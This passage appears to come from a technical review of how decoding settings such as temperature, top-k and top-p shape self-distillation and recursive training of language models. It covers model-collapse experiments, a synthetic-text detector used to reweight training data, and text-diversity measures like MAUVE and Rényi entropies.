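| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | T = 1.2, k = 20, p = 0.95 | 66.1% | 68.2% | 76.7% | 80.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | T = 1.1, k = 20, p = 0.95 | 54.5% | 57.8% | 67.5% | 71.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | T = 1.2, no truncation | 69.1% | 74.4% | 86.1% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | T = 0.8, k = 20, p = 0.8 | 12.7% | 16.2% | 23.0% | 24.0% |

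All six models improved. Qwen3-30B-Instruct's largest gains were on hard problems, where pass@5 rose from 31.1% to 54.1%. The two Qwen instruct models also made large gains on an older set of 374 problems, at 8.5 and 11.4 points of pass@1, while Llama and Qwen3-30B-Thinking gained only 0.8 points each.

Adjusting the original model's temperature did not improve it as much as self-distillation did. When Zhang and colleagues varied the temperature of the original Qwen3-30B-Instruct, its pass@1 stayed between 41.3% and 43.5%. The self-distilled models outscored the originals at their best temperatures by 11.8 points for Qwen3-30B-Instruct and 5.8 for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, but by only 2.2 and 1.1 for the smaller and larger thinking models. The GPT-OSS result is harder to interpret because its training samples were not truncated, and Zhang and colleagues used top-k and top-p when testing the trained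 model but not the original. Some of the gain may therefore come from truncation at test time.

### Whether pass@5 measures variety

In the Qwen models, pass@5 rose by more than pass@1, which Zhang and colleagues take as a sign that self-distillation preserved or even increased variety. The result rules out a model that writes the same program every time, since its pass@5 would equal its pass@1. But higher accuracy alone can also raise pass@5 by more than pass@1. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability x, at least one of five succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − x)^5, which rises faster than x whenever x is below about 33%. For example, raising x from 5% to 15% raises pass@5 from 23% to 56%, even if all the correct programs are identical.

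Hard problems are mostly in this range, so one would expect a larger gain at pass@5 there anyway. For Llama and GPT-OSS, pass@5 rose by less than pass@1. A direct test would count the different algorithms among the correct solutions.

### Forks and locks

Zhang and colleagues explain the gains by distinguishing two kinds of position in a program. At a "lock", only one token is right, and at a "fork", several tokens lead to different valid solutions. In a Python function that finds the largest number in a list called `nums`, the start of the body is a fork. The model could write `return` to call Python's built-in maximum, `best` to keep a running maximum, or `nums` to sort the list first. The position after `for x in nums` is a lock, because the next token has to be a colon.

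In the table, the original model gives 5% of the probability at each position to 100 unsuitable tokens. The last column uses the settings for Qwen3-30B-Instruct.

| Position and next token | Original | Training samples |
|---|---|---|
| Fork: `return` | 0.550 | 0.487 |
| Fork: `best` | 0.250 | 0.297 |
| Fork: `nums` | 0.150 | 0.216 |
| Fork: 100 unsuitable tokens | 0.050 | 0 |
| Lock: colon | 0.950 | 1 |
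| Lock: 100 unsuitable tokens | 0.050 | 0 |

At the lock, after raising the temperature to 1.6 and keeping the top 20 tokens, the colon has 85% of the probability. That exceeds the top-p threshold of 0.8, so top-p removes every other token. At the fork, `return` and `best` together reach only 71%, so top-p also keeps `nums`. The same settings therefore keep the one right token at the lock and all three at the fork, and the high temperature makes those three more equally likely. The entropy of the fork falls from 1.93 to 1.50 bits because the unsuitable tokens are gone, but the entropy among the three good tokens rises from 1.38 to 1.50 bits.

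Fine-tuning passes both changes on to the model. At each position, the training loss splits into two parts:

loss = −log m + (cross-entropy within the kept set)

Here m is the total probability that the model gives to the kept tokens. The first part pushes m towards 1 by lowering the logit of every removed token in proportion to that token's current probability. The second part trains the model to match the more even odds among the kept tokens. With pure sampling, the expected update would be zero, because it is the sum of the gradients of all the token probabilities, which always add up to 1.

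Measurements on Qwen3-30B-Instruct fit this account. After training, the most likely tokens had a larger share of the probability. When the temperature was raised at test time, more tokens also passed the truncation than in the original model, where often only one did.

### Multiplying the temperatures

As the ferry example showed, when a model is trained on samples drawn at one temperature and then used at another, the two temperatures multiply, provided that the model fits the samples perfectly and neither step removes any tokens. A model trained on samples drawn at 1.5 and used at 0.8 should then behave like the original model at 1.2.

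Zhang and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3-30B-Instruct without truncating the training samples. They used five training temperatures from 0.5 to 2.0 and test temperatures from 0.6 to 1.5. A quadratic curve based only on the product of the two temperatures accounted for three quarters of the variation in pass@1 scores (R² = 0.75) and peaked at a product of about 1.2.

Truncation breaks the rule because the set of kept tokens depends on the training temperature alone. At a lock where only the colon survived, no later temperature can bring the other tokens back. The best truncated run in this search had a training temperature of 2.0, a test temperature of 1.1 and top-k at 10. It reached 49.7%, above every untruncated run, with a product of 2.2. (These runs used fewer training steps than the main experiment, which reached 55.3%.)

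### What training adds to decoding

A perfectly fitted student sampled at T = 1 only reproduces the original model's output under the training settings, so training has no obvious advantage over decoding. Zhang and colleagues prove that applying temperature, top-k and top-p once each, in any order, keeps some number of the most likely tokens and raises their probabilities to one common power. A single setting therefore can't sharpen locks and flatten forks independently. They argue that training avoids this limit by changing the probabilities that the decoding rule acts on.

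The paper's toy simulation shows a simpler benefit. A program has to pass one fork and three locks, with 16 possible tokens at each. The original model does best at a temperature of 0.64, where it succeeds 8.3% of the time. A model that has perfectly learned samples truncated with top-p at 0.85 succeeds 13.8% of the time at a temperature of 2.09. At that temperature, the right token at a lock still has just over 80% of the probability, so top-p at 0.80 keeps only that token, while the options at the fork are nearly equally likely.

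But because this student fits its data perfectly, the whole gain comes from truncating, raising the temperature, and truncating again. Software could apply the same steps to the original model without training. In the tests described earlier, La Rosa likewise found that top-p preserved accuracy much better when applied before a high temperature than after it. Zhang and colleagues argue that truncating first would not be enough, because the cut would still depend on the original model's probabilities. Their decoding experiments vary the temperature in the standard order, so they do not show how much of the gain truncating twice could recover.

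Another experiment suggests that training does contribute to the improvement. Zhang and colleagues sampled solutions from Qwen3-30B-Instruct at a temperature of 2.0 with no truncation. About 62% of the responses contained no usable code, and some began as sensible Python but turned into a jumble of languages. After training on all of these responses, the model still reached a pass@1 of 48.1% and a pass@5 of 64.0%, with truncation only at test time. The 48.1% somewhat overstates the model's performance, because it comes from the best of 100 combinations of checkpoint and test temperature, chosen on the test problems. However, 62 of the 100 combinations beat the original model.

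There were too few working programs for them to be the main source of this gain. The multiplication rule does not explain it either. The best test temperature was 0.9, where a perfectly fitted student would be identical to the original at 1.8 with the same truncation afterwards. The original never scored above 43.5% in the temperature search. Unless it does unexpectedly well at 1.8, the rest of the gain must come from how a real network departs from a perfect fit, which the theory does not cover.

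### Self-training as sharpening

*Self-Improvement in Language Models* (2024) gives a broader theory that treats many kinds of self-training as "sharpening", meaning any process that shifts a model towards the responses it is most certain about, for example those to which it gives the highest probability. Greedy decoding, low temperature and beam search are token-by-token approximations of sharpening. Self-training can teach the model to produce the sharpened responses directly, so that users don't have to repeat a compute-heavy search for every answer. Kim and Rush's student fits this description well, since the probability of its greedy output rose from 0.9% to 16.9%.

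Sharpening helps only if certainty goes with quality. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and three wrong answers 0.2 each. Squaring and rescaling the probabilities raises the right answer to 0.57. If the model instead gives 0.4 to a wrong answer and 0.2 to the right one, the same operation lowers the right answer to 0.14. In general, if α is the power and r the quality of a response, the average quality changes at the rate

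d(average of r)/dα = Cov(r, log p)

where the covariance is positive when better responses tend to be more probable. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) tested this with artificial quality scores and found that the gain grew roughly in proportion to the covariance. It also trained students on samples from the tempered distribution over whole texts. They did better than the original model did with plain sampling, low temperature or whole-text tempering.

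Apple's method only partly sharpens the distribution. Truncation concentrates probability on the likely tokens, but a training temperature of 1.6 evens out the probabilities of the tokens that remain. For Qwen3-30B-Instruct, the product of the training and test temperatures was 1.44, while the recommended temperature for the original model was 0.7. In *Let the Data Decide* (2026), by contrast, students learned directly from a teacher's probabilities for the 256 most likely tokens, and low temperatures of 0.25 to 0.5 worked best on standard benchmarks. Its explanation is that very low temperatures hide useful alternatives and high ones blur the tokens that have to be exact, which closely resembles the conflict between forks and locks.

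### Other models, other tasks and more rounds

The closest independent test had mixed results. Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own solutions, sampled at temperature 0.8 and top-p 0.95. Training without a correctness filter lowered the model's programming scores on LiveCodeBench v5 and v6 but raised its mathematics score on the 2026 AIME from 59.3% to 62.3%. When the model trained only on solutions that passed its own repeated checks, its programming scores rose from 45.1% to 49.0% on v5 and from 37.5% to 41.9% on v6.

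Lee and Liang used a lower temperature, a milder cut and a different version of the model from Apple's, so their experiment does not replicate Apple's recipe. It does show that training on truncated samples does not reliably improve a model by itself. Zhang and colleagues chose different settings for different models, and a poor choice could well remove the benefit.

Training only on programming also lowered the smaller models' scores on some other tests. Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 47.5% to 31.7% on a test of writing shell commands and from 61.3% to 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Llama-3.1-8B dropped from 4.7% to 0.3% on the AIME, often because it answered with a block of code instead of a number. The two 30-billion-parameter Qwen models stayed within about two points of their original scores on nearly all such tests.

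All of Apple's results come from a single round of training, and none of the tests measures the variety of open-ended writing. An unlikely token at a lock in code is an error that a test can catch, but in a story or an encyclopaedia article, an unlikely token may be a rare name or an apt, unusual verb. Losing it would not lower a pass@k score.

Open-ended text also has much wider forks than most programs do, such as the earlier case of 400 equally likely words. A high temperature has no effect there because the words are already equally likely. Top-k at 20 keeps 20 of them, and top-p at 0.8 then keeps 16. If each new model fitted its data perfectly and the same settings produced the next dataset, four words would be left after nine rounds.

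## Recursive training with six decoding methods compared

The figure of four remaining words assumes a perfect fit, which no real network achieves, so only experiments can show what repeated sampling does to a real model. Early experiments each used one decoding rule throughout, so they could not isolate its effect. Drayson and colleagues later ran the same training loop with six decoding rules.

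### Three loops with a fixed decoding rule

Shumailov and colleagues used beam search. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, Meta's 125-million-parameter model, on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The model then read each 64-token block of the training text and wrote the next 64 tokens with a beam width of five, and this output became the next training set. Fine-tuning on the real articles lowered held-out perplexity from 115 to 34. Training on generated text raised the later models' perplexity by 20 to 28 points, but the increase was minor when every round kept a random 10% of the original text. Given a prompt about the designers of medieval parish churches, the round 0 model wrote a muddled passage on church architecture, and the round 9 model listed jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

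To test whether this kind of repetition was the whole problem, Shumailov and colleagues repeated the experiment with a repetition penalty of 2.0, far above the 1.2 that *CTRL* had recommended. Perplexity doubled compared with the original, because the penalty pushed the models into less likely continuations and the next models learned from those. Evidently, collapse can happen without repetitive loops. But the test doesn't settle what role beam search plays, because beam search with a penalty still selects for probable text, and the penalty adds a second distortion.

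Guo, Shang and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity*, trained six models in a row on each of three writing tasks, starting each model from a fresh copy of OPT-350M. They chose a different temperature and top-p for each task. The last three columns of the table give the percentage of three-word sequences that are unique.

| Task | Temperature | Top-p | Human text | First model | Sixth model |
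|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 0.3 | 0.1 | 81.1 | 68.5 | 49.2 |
| Scientific abstracts | 0.5 | 0.5 | 75.0 | 48.3 | 29.5 |
| Stories | 0.7 | 0.9 | 70.6 | 44.2 | 38.6 |

The first model was trained only on human text, so its shortfall comes from its own errors and decoding settings, not from recursion. For stories, this first step accounts for 26 of the 32 points lost. Researchers often link to their code in abstracts, and the later models exaggerated this by stringing several invented links together.

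Guo and colleagues conclude that creative tasks lose variety fastest. Their results support this for sentence structure, where the score for stories fell by more than half between the first model and the sixth, but not for three-word sequences, where stories lost the least after the first model. Stories also had the loosest sampling settings, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the decoder. In two further runs on stories, adding fresh human text at each round slowed the decline only slightly, and discarding the 20% of texts that a grammar filter rated lowest sped it up.

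Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf (2023), in *Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output*, used a task where a computer can check every output. They trained a model with 10.6 million parameters from scratch on 10,000 true logical expressions, such as "not ( True and False )". They then sampled 10,000 new expressions from it at T = 0.8, trained a new model on those alone, and continued for 50 models. About a fifth of the first model's expressions were false, but practically all of the sixth model's were true. However, the number of different expressions held steady for only about ten models, then dropped to around 400 by the 15th and below ten by the 21st, and the 39th model produced only one.

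Temperature is the most likely cause. With 10,000 samples per round, finite sampling alone should take thousands of rounds to leave one survivor, whereas ten rounds at T = 0.8 are equivalent to one round at T = 0.11. Another of their experiments fits this explanation. When half the starting expressions were true and half false, one of five runs moved quickly to all true, one moved quickly to all false, one drifted towards true and two stayed evenly split. Lowering the temperature would amplify chance imbalances in this way. A control run at T = 1 could have shown whether temperature was the cause, but none of the three studies included one.

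### Two scores for generated text

Drayson and colleagues measured variety within each text by n-gram diversity. Its standard form, as in *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022), amounts to multiplying three shares:

D = (unique pairs / all pairs) × (unique triples / all triples) × (unique quadruples / all quadruples)

*A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* found that 31% of pairs, 35% of triples and 38% of quadruples were unique in text generated by a small GPT-2 model with greedy decoding. The product of these shares is 0.04, compared with 0.95 for human text.

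A jumble of random words would score close to 1 for diversity, so the score should be paired with a measure that detects nonsense. Pillutla, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) designed one in *MAUVE*, which penalises a model both for writing text that people would not write and for failing to write text that they would. Greedy loops are an example of the first error, and truncation causes the second.

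The usual way to measure either error is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the human distribution P and the model's distribution Q:

KL(P|Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x) / Q(x))

This is infinite if people write any text that the model cannot, which truncation practically guarantees. Pillutla and colleagues therefore compare both distributions with a blend of the two, R = λP + (1 − λ)Q. Suppose half of human texts are news and half are stories, and a model writes only news. KL(P|Q) is infinite, but the divergence from P to an even blend is only 0.14. As λ goes from 0 to 1, the points

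(exp(−c·KL(Q|R)), exp(−c·KL(P|R)))

trace a curve, where c is a scaling constant, usually 5. MAUVE is the area under that curve and equals 1 only if the two distributions are identical.

The program works with samples because nobody can list every possible text. It uses a language model to turn each text into a list of numbers, sorts the lists into 500 clusters, and compares how often human and generated texts land in each. For the largest GPT-2, Pillutla and colleagues report scores of 0.02 with greedy decoding, 0.88 with pure sampling and 0.94 with top-p. Across eight combinations of model and decoder, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.95 with people's ratings of how human the text seemed, against 0.60 for self-BLEU. With only 500 clusters, though, the score is presumably much better at detecting a change in the kind of text than the loss of a rare name.

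### Nine rounds with six rules

Drayson and colleagues compared the smallest version of GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and SmolLM2, a newer Hugging Face model with 360 million. Each text began with 256 tokens from WikiText-2, and the model wrote the next 256. In each round, they started again from the original pretrained model and fine-tuned it with a single pass over the new text.

The next table shows the results for each rule, with diversity and MAUVE multiplied by 100. Each arrow goes from the value for the round 0 model's text to the value for the round 9 model's text. Human text has a diversity of 88.8. Held-out perplexity started at about 29.3 for GPT-2 and 13.4 for SmolLM2 under every rule, because decoding had not yet affected training at round 0. The two models split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities are not directly comparable.

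| Decoding rule | GPT-2: perplexity, round 9 | GPT-2: diversity | GPT-2: MAUVE | SmolLM2: perplexity, round 9 | SmolLM2: diversity | SmolLM2: MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 82.7 | 1.0 → 0.7 | 1.0 → 1.0 | 90.2 | 7.0 → 3.0 | 4.3 → 1.1 |
| Beam search, width 5 | 78.1 | 16.8 → 10.9 | 0.9 → 1.3 | 88.9 | 6.8 → 2.9 | 3.9 → 1.1 |
| Pure sampling | 58.6 | 94.9 → 99.8 | 90.2 → 7.2 | 14.8 | 90.8 → 91.6 | 91.3 → 83.8 |
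| T = 0.9 | 44.6 | 87.8 → 25.1 | 94.2 → 22.7 | 23.7 | 83.0 → 24.4 | 91.5 → 21.7 |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 48.4 | 84.6 → 70.2 | 95.2 → 70.0 | 19.0 | 82.6 → 57.4 | 95.5 → 68.4 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 49.0 | 92.3 → 86.7 | 91.0 → 57.4 | 21.8 | 87.4 → 47.4 | 94.4 → 67.4 |

Greedy decoding and beam search did the most damage to perplexity on both models. The text they produced was already full of loops at round 0, so the next model learned to loop from the first synthetic dataset. The damage came mostly in the early rounds and then levelled off, whereas under the other four methods it grew roughly linearly. This is consistent with the theory, because if each model fit its training data perfectly, greedy decoding would have nothing left to remove after one round.

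For GPT-2, the six methods rank differently by next-token accuracy, the share of human tokens that the model ranks first. Accuracy started at 38.7% and fell least with beam search, to 35.2%, and greedy decoding, to 34.9%. It fell most with pure sampling, to 32.5%. Greedy text contains only the top choice at each step, so a model trained on it can keep guessing fairly well while its probabilities for other tokens get worse. On SmolLM2, however, greedy decoding and beam search did worst by accuracy too, at 44.0%, compared with more than 46% for the other methods.

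### A mild temperature, repeated

Sampling at T = 0.9 without truncation cut diversity to about a quarter of the maximum on both models, much lower than top-k or top-p did. The round 0 results did not predict this drop. In that round, text sampled at 0.9 was between top-k and top-p text in diversity on both models, and on GPT-2 its diversity was the closest of the six methods to that of human text.

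This fits the theory, in which tempering compounds at every round while top-k changes nothing after the first round. If every model fit its training data perfectly, text from the round 9 model would match text sampled from the round 0 model at T = 0.35. That is 0.9 to the tenth power, because the temperature is applied in each of the nine rounds and again when the last model generates text. In practice, diversity under top-k kept falling, from 82.6 to 57.4 on SmolLM2, so finite data and imperfect fitting must also have contributed.

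Another experiment isolates the effect of temperature more cleanly. *Mitigating Model Collapse through Dreaming Learning* trained an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, and kept all earlier data in the pool. Validation loss rose by 0.0087 per round at T = 0.7, about 90 times as fast as at T = 1, where it rose by less than 0.0001 per round.

On GPT-2, perplexity gave little sign of the damage at T = 0.9. This method ended with the lowest perplexity of all six, although its text had become far more repetitive than with top-k or top-p. In the ferry example, perplexity likewise rose far less after cooling than after truncation. On SmolLM2, however, T = 0.9 was the worst of the four random methods by perplexity too.

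The lead of T = 0.9 over truncation also depends partly on the measure. N-gram diversity measures repetition within a text, while self-BLEU measures overlap between texts. By self-BLEU, the three rules made SmolLM2's outputs about equally similar to one another, with final scores of 61.6 for T = 0.9, 61.2 for top-k and 60.9 for top-p (human text scores 42.9). On GPT-2, T = 0.9 was clearly worse by this measure as well, at 54.6 against 42.1 for top-k and 26.9 for top-p.

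### Why pure sampling spared only one model

After nine rounds with pure sampling, SmolLM2's perplexity had risen by only a tenth and the diversity of its text had hardly changed. GPT-2's perplexity doubled, its MAUVE score fell from 90 to 7, and its diversity rose to 99.8. At that level, almost no pair of words occurs twice in a text, whereas even careful human writers repeat common pairs such as "of the". GPT-2's Flesch score, which falls as words and sentences get longer, dropped from 41 to −10, compared with 50 for the human articles.

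In principle, training a model on pure samples of its own output need not change it. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) tested this by training a model repeatedly on its own answers. When the model trained once on each exact sample, the entropy of its output stayed flat for five rounds. In the paper's main loop, the model grew overconfident. Most of this came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from top-p truncation.

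Drayson and colleagues also made a single pass, but their loop restarts from the pretrained model each time. The model therefore has to learn the previous model's distribution from scratch in every round, which adds new errors. These errors probably differ in size between GPT-2 and SmolLM2. Signs of this were already visible at round 0, when GPT-2's pure samples exceeded the diversity of human text by 6.1 points and SmolLM2's by 2.0. GPT-2 was also more than three times as far as SmolLM2 from human text in self-BLEU and Flesch score, but their MAUVE scores were almost the same.

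Small differences in fit can grow large over nine rounds. As in the earlier calculation, a model that misplaces 2% of its probability each round has misplaced about 17% after nine, while one that misplaces 0.2% has misplaced only 1.8%. In a 256-token continuation, that means 43 stray tokens versus five, before counting the effect of each stray token on those that follow. These percentages are invented, but the mechanism would explain why truncation helped one model and hurt the other. On GPT-2, top-k and top-p removed much of the misplaced probability before the next model could learn it, and MAUVE ended at 70 and 57 instead of 7. SmolLM2 had less misplaced probability to remove, so the same two rules mostly removed legitimate variety.

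Other models, like GPT-2, have produced text that is diverse but incoherent. Liu and Han mainly study repetition caused by reused random seeds. When they removed the seed problem, the output of three of their five models became incoherent while the diversity scores stayed high.

### Perplexity moving in opposite directions

Drayson and colleagues also used the round 0 model, which had trained only on human text, to measure the perplexity of each text that GPT-2 generated in later rounds. Human text made up a third of each training pool. With top-k, the scores fell and clustered more tightly, so the later models were generating more text to which the round 0 model assigned high probability. With pure sampling, the scores rose and spread out.

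Both shifts move the text away from human writing, and the decoding method determines which one dominates. Truncation discards unlikely tokens at every round, including the latest model's errors, so probability concentrates on the most likely continuations. Without truncation, those errors stay in the data and the next model learns them. Shumailov and colleagues saw some of both shifts with beam search. Generated texts concentrated at low perplexity, as expected from a search for probable text, but later rounds also had a longer tail of texts that the first model would never have produced.

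### What six settings can show

Each decoding method appears at only one setting, so the results do not show that temperature generally narrows text more than truncation does. Top-k with k = 5, for example, might well have narrowed it more than T = 0.9 did. The next section covers finer sweeps of temperature and top-p, which partly address this. The table also has no error bars, so the ranking of top-k and top-p by GPT-2's perplexity (48.4 against 49.0) means little.

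The models had 117 and 360 million parameters, which is small by current standards. Drayson and colleagues cite other work suggesting that collapse is worse in larger models. With pure sampling, their larger model did much better than the smaller one, but it is also newer and was trained differently, so size may not be the reason. In every run, each round fine-tuned the original pretrained weights, and human text made up the first half of every document. A loop that kept training the same weights, without human text, could drift faster.

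### Resampling with a detector

The loops in the table contain no human continuations. For a more realistic case, Drayson and colleagues mixed human and synthetic text without labels and tried to prevent the model from degrading by estimating which text was synthetic. They trained ModernBERT, a 150-million-parameter network that processes text but doesn't generate it, to estimate the probability q that a machine wrote a document. Its training data included output from 27 language models. It correctly classified 86% of documents from sources outside its training data, including GPT-4.

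They then drew a new training set from the pool, giving document i the weight

w_i = (1 − q_i)^b / Σ_j (1 − q_j)^b

The exponent b corrects for the detector's tendency to label too much text as machine-written. The formula gives b a value of about 7.5, so a document with q = 0.2 is about 35 times as likely to enter the training set as one with q = 0.5. The sample contains 1.5 times as many documents as the pool, and each document can be repeated up to ten times.

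Drayson and colleagues tested this with top-k on both models, pure sampling on GPT-2 and T = 0.9 on SmolLM2, in three mixtures of human and synthetic text. After nine rounds, perplexity was lower in every case than with training on the whole pool, by 4% to 26% on GPT-2 and 1.5% to 3.6% on SmolLM2. The resampling also raised the diversity of SmolLM2's text at T = 0.9 by 11% to 20%, and slightly lowered the diversity of GPT-2's text under pure sampling, which had been too high. But MAUVE fell by more than 10% in two of the three mixtures for SmolLM2 at T = 0.9. The final version of the paper, published in November 2025, extends the test of the detector to four models with up to 1.7 billion parameters.

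Adding human text to the training pool preserved more diversity than resampling with the detector. In one mixture, a third of the pool was human text, a third came from the latest model and a third from earlier models. With SmolLM2 at T = 0.9 and no resampling, diversity in this mixture fell from 83 to 71 over nine rounds, compared with a fall to 24 in the fully synthetic loop. Resampling with the detector raised the mixture's final figure to 80.

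Training on the resampled pool even gave better results than using a perfect filter to keep only the human text. Drayson and colleagues take this as evidence that well-chosen synthetic text is valuable, but some of the advantage could come from extra training on the human text. When half the pool is human text, a perfect filter keeps only that half, while resampling draws one and a half times as many documents as the pool contains, mostly ones that look human-written. The resampled model may therefore train on each human document about three times.

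## Varying temperature and truncation together, and why diversity measures disagree

Drayson and colleagues ran each decoding rule at only one setting. Srivastava varied temperature and top-p together over a grid and scored the resulting text with several diversity measures. The scores for the same text often moved in opposite directions.

### A grid of temperatures and cuts

Srivastava started from the smallest GPT-2 model and took human text from five books, including Jane Austen's *Emma* and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. In each round, Srivastava gave the current model 256 openings of 16 tokens from these books, and the model continued each by up to 176 tokens. Srivastava then fine-tuned the model on the continuations, with two passes over the data, and repeated the cycle for nine rounds. Srivastava tested 15 combinations of temperature and top-p, with five random seeds for each.

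Srivastava used the settings under test only to generate the training text. For measurement, every model generated text at T = 1 and top-p 0.95, so that differences between the texts reflected what the models had learned. The table shows the change over nine rounds in the number of different words (word types) and in perplexity on Austen's *Persuasion*, which was kept out of the training books.

| Top-p | T | Change in word types | Held-out perplexity, relative to round 0 |
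|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no truncation) | 0.70 | −95% | 11.6× |
| 1 | 0.90 | −87% | 7.8× |
| 1 | 1.00 | −43% | 3.8× |
| 1 | 1.10 | +85% | 8.1× |
| 1 | 1.50 | +248% | 109.8× |
| 0.8 | 1.00 | −95% | 22.4× |
| 0.8 | 1.25 | +18% | 14.1× |
| 0.8 | 1.50 | −23% | 98.9× |
| 0.6 | 1.00 | −95% | 11.6× |
| 0.6 | 1.18 | −95% | 37.3× |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | −92% | 8.1× |
| 0.4 | 1.30 | −96% | 24.9× |

Every setting made the model worse, but pure sampling harmed it least. A temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.8 each removed 95% of the word types. At a temperature of 1.1, the vocabulary grew by 85%, but perplexity was 8.1 times worse, so much of the growth was probably noise.

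A modest rise in temperature can offset part of the harm from mild truncation. At top-p 0.8, raising T from 1 to 1.25 turned the loss of word types into a small gain, and perplexity grew by a factor of 14.1 instead of 22.4. At top-p 0.6 and 0.4, raising the temperature only made perplexity worse. No combination in the grid did as well as T = 1 with no truncation. Srivastava also found that a modest rise helped in a separate sweep at top-p 0.95, which began with a GPT-2 already fine-tuned on human text. Perplexity rose from 50 to 437 at T = 1, to 306 at T = 1.0625 and to 999 at T = 1.25.

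At T = 1, perplexity rose less with top-p at 0.4 than at 0.8, so tighter truncation did not always do more harm. Heavily truncated text may become so predictable after a few rounds that the next model learns little more from it. That would match the early levelling off that Drayson and colleagues saw with greedy decoding.

### From counting words to watching the commonest one

Counting word types is one end of a family of measures called Rényi entropies. Each has an order α, and p_i is the share of the text that word i makes up:

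H_α = log₂(Σ p_i^α) / (1 − α)

At order 0, every p_i^α equals 1, so the sum counts the word types. As α approaches 1, the formula approaches the ordinary (Shannon) entropy. At order 2, it equals −log₂ of the collision probability. As α grows without limit, it approaches −log₂ of the largest share, known as min-entropy. A higher order therefore gives more weight to common words.

Suppose a text of 16 words uses "the" eight times, "fog" twice and six other words once each. A later text of the same length uses only four different words, four times each.

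| | Order 0 (word types) | Order 1 (Shannon) | Order 2 (collision) | Order ∞ (commonest word) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First text | 3.00 bits | 2.38 | 1.79 | 1.00 |
| Second text | 2.00 bits | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The second text has lost half its vocabulary, but its most common word makes up a quarter of the text instead of half. It is less varied at orders 0 and 1 and more varied at order 2 and above. Ecologists use the same formulas for species. They call the number of types richness and the equality of their shares evenness, so in their terms the second text is less rich but more even.

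Other studies have found such reversals outside recursive training. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026) compared the landmarks in pictures from several image models. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 ranked third by number of different landmarks but first at orders above roughly 1, while GPT Image 1 ranked last at every order. France and Albinsson (2026), in *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models*, compared 173 students' impressions of American cities with answers from six language models and found that entropy and concentration measures can rank human and model text differently.

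For this reason *Metric Hub* (2026), a guide to data-quality measures for medical AI, advises comparing several orders. It also warns that these measures reward uniform distributions, which are not always desirable. Word frequencies in human language are far from uniform, and a text that used "the" no more often than "fog" would score well even though it would be badly written.

### Four crossing temperatures

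Srivastava added five temperatures between 0.85 and 1.05 to the runs without truncation, then looked for the training temperature at which each measure would be the same after nine rounds as at the start. The measure falls at lower temperatures and rises at higher ones. The last column shows results from a repeat with five new seeds, for which Srivastava fixed the method in advance.

| Measure | Crossing temperature | Repeat with new seeds |
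|---|---|---|
| Min-entropy (commonest word) | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Collision entropy | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Shannon entropy | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Word types | 1.035 | 1.032 |

Training at T = 0.9 lowered all four measures, and training at T = 1.1 raised all four. Between these temperatures, whether diversity rose or fell depended on the measure. At T = 0.98, the text lost word types and Shannon entropy but gained collision entropy and min-entropy. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, all three entropies would switch from falling to rising at exactly T = 1, and the number of possible words would not change at any temperature.

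The third decimal means little, because Srivastava drew straight lines between tested temperatures that were up to 0.05 apart. The order of the four crossings is more reliable, because it held in all 4,000 random resamplings of the seeds and in the repeat.

The interval also varies by model. It ran from about 0.98 to 1.05 for a German GPT-2, from 0.94 to 1.02 for OLMo-2 (1.5 billion parameters), and from 0.88 to 0.96 for GPT-2 trained with LoRA, which adjusts a small set of added parameters and leaves the original weights unchanged. Pure sampling therefore made the LoRA model's text more varied by every measure, while it made the fully fine-tuned GPT-2's text poorer in vocabulary but more even.

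In the fully fine-tuned GPT-2, the gain in evenness came entirely from function words. Over nine rounds at T = 1, "the" fell from 4.9% to 1.8% of all words, and the chance that two randomly chosen words match fell from 0.78% to 0.41%. Ten words (the, to, and, of, a, in, I, that, it, he) account for the entire drop in that chance. When Srivastava removed the 50 most common words and measured the rest, all four measures fell. English needs function words, so their decline may well reflect broken grammar, but word counts are not enough to test this.

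### Why pure sampling made the text more even

The earlier formula for finite data predicts that pure sampling should raise the collision probability C, but in GPT-2 it fell. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a decomposition that helps to explain this. Let p be the target distribution, q the fitted one, and b_i the average error in the probability of token i over many separate fits. Then, on average,

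C(q) − C(p) = variance of q + Σ b_i² + 2 Σ p_i b_i

The first two terms can only raise the collision probability. The finite-data formula contains only the first because it was derived for errors that average to zero. The last term is negative when fitting tends to move probability from common tokens to rare ones, and it can outweigh the other two. Suppose the target probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, and every fit gives 0.7 and 0.3. The variance is zero, the squared errors add up to 0.02, and the last term is −0.12, so the collision probability falls from 0.68 to 0.58.

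A simulation by Srivastava shows that a small amount of this error is enough. It replaces the network with a list of word frequencies, draws 13,000 words per round, and spreads 2% of the probability evenly over the vocabulary after each refit. Min-entropy and collision entropy then crossed at temperatures of about 0.99, Shannon entropy at 1.005 and word types at 1.129. The outer measures cross in the same order as in GPT-2, though at different temperatures. Without the 2%, the number of word types did not recover at any temperature tested.

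GPT-2's next-token probabilities changed in a similar way. Srivastava had the models predict human text before and after nine rounds at T = 1. The probability outside the 50 most likely tokens rose from 22.6% to 28.6% on average, so the predictions became less concentrated among fairly likely tokens. But the number of tokens with a probability above one in a million fell from 6,728 to 3,665, so the model also lost much of its far tail.

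Word counts also mix two sources of variety. For the average of the next-token distributions in a text, Srivastava writes the collision probability as

C(text) = C(within contexts) − V

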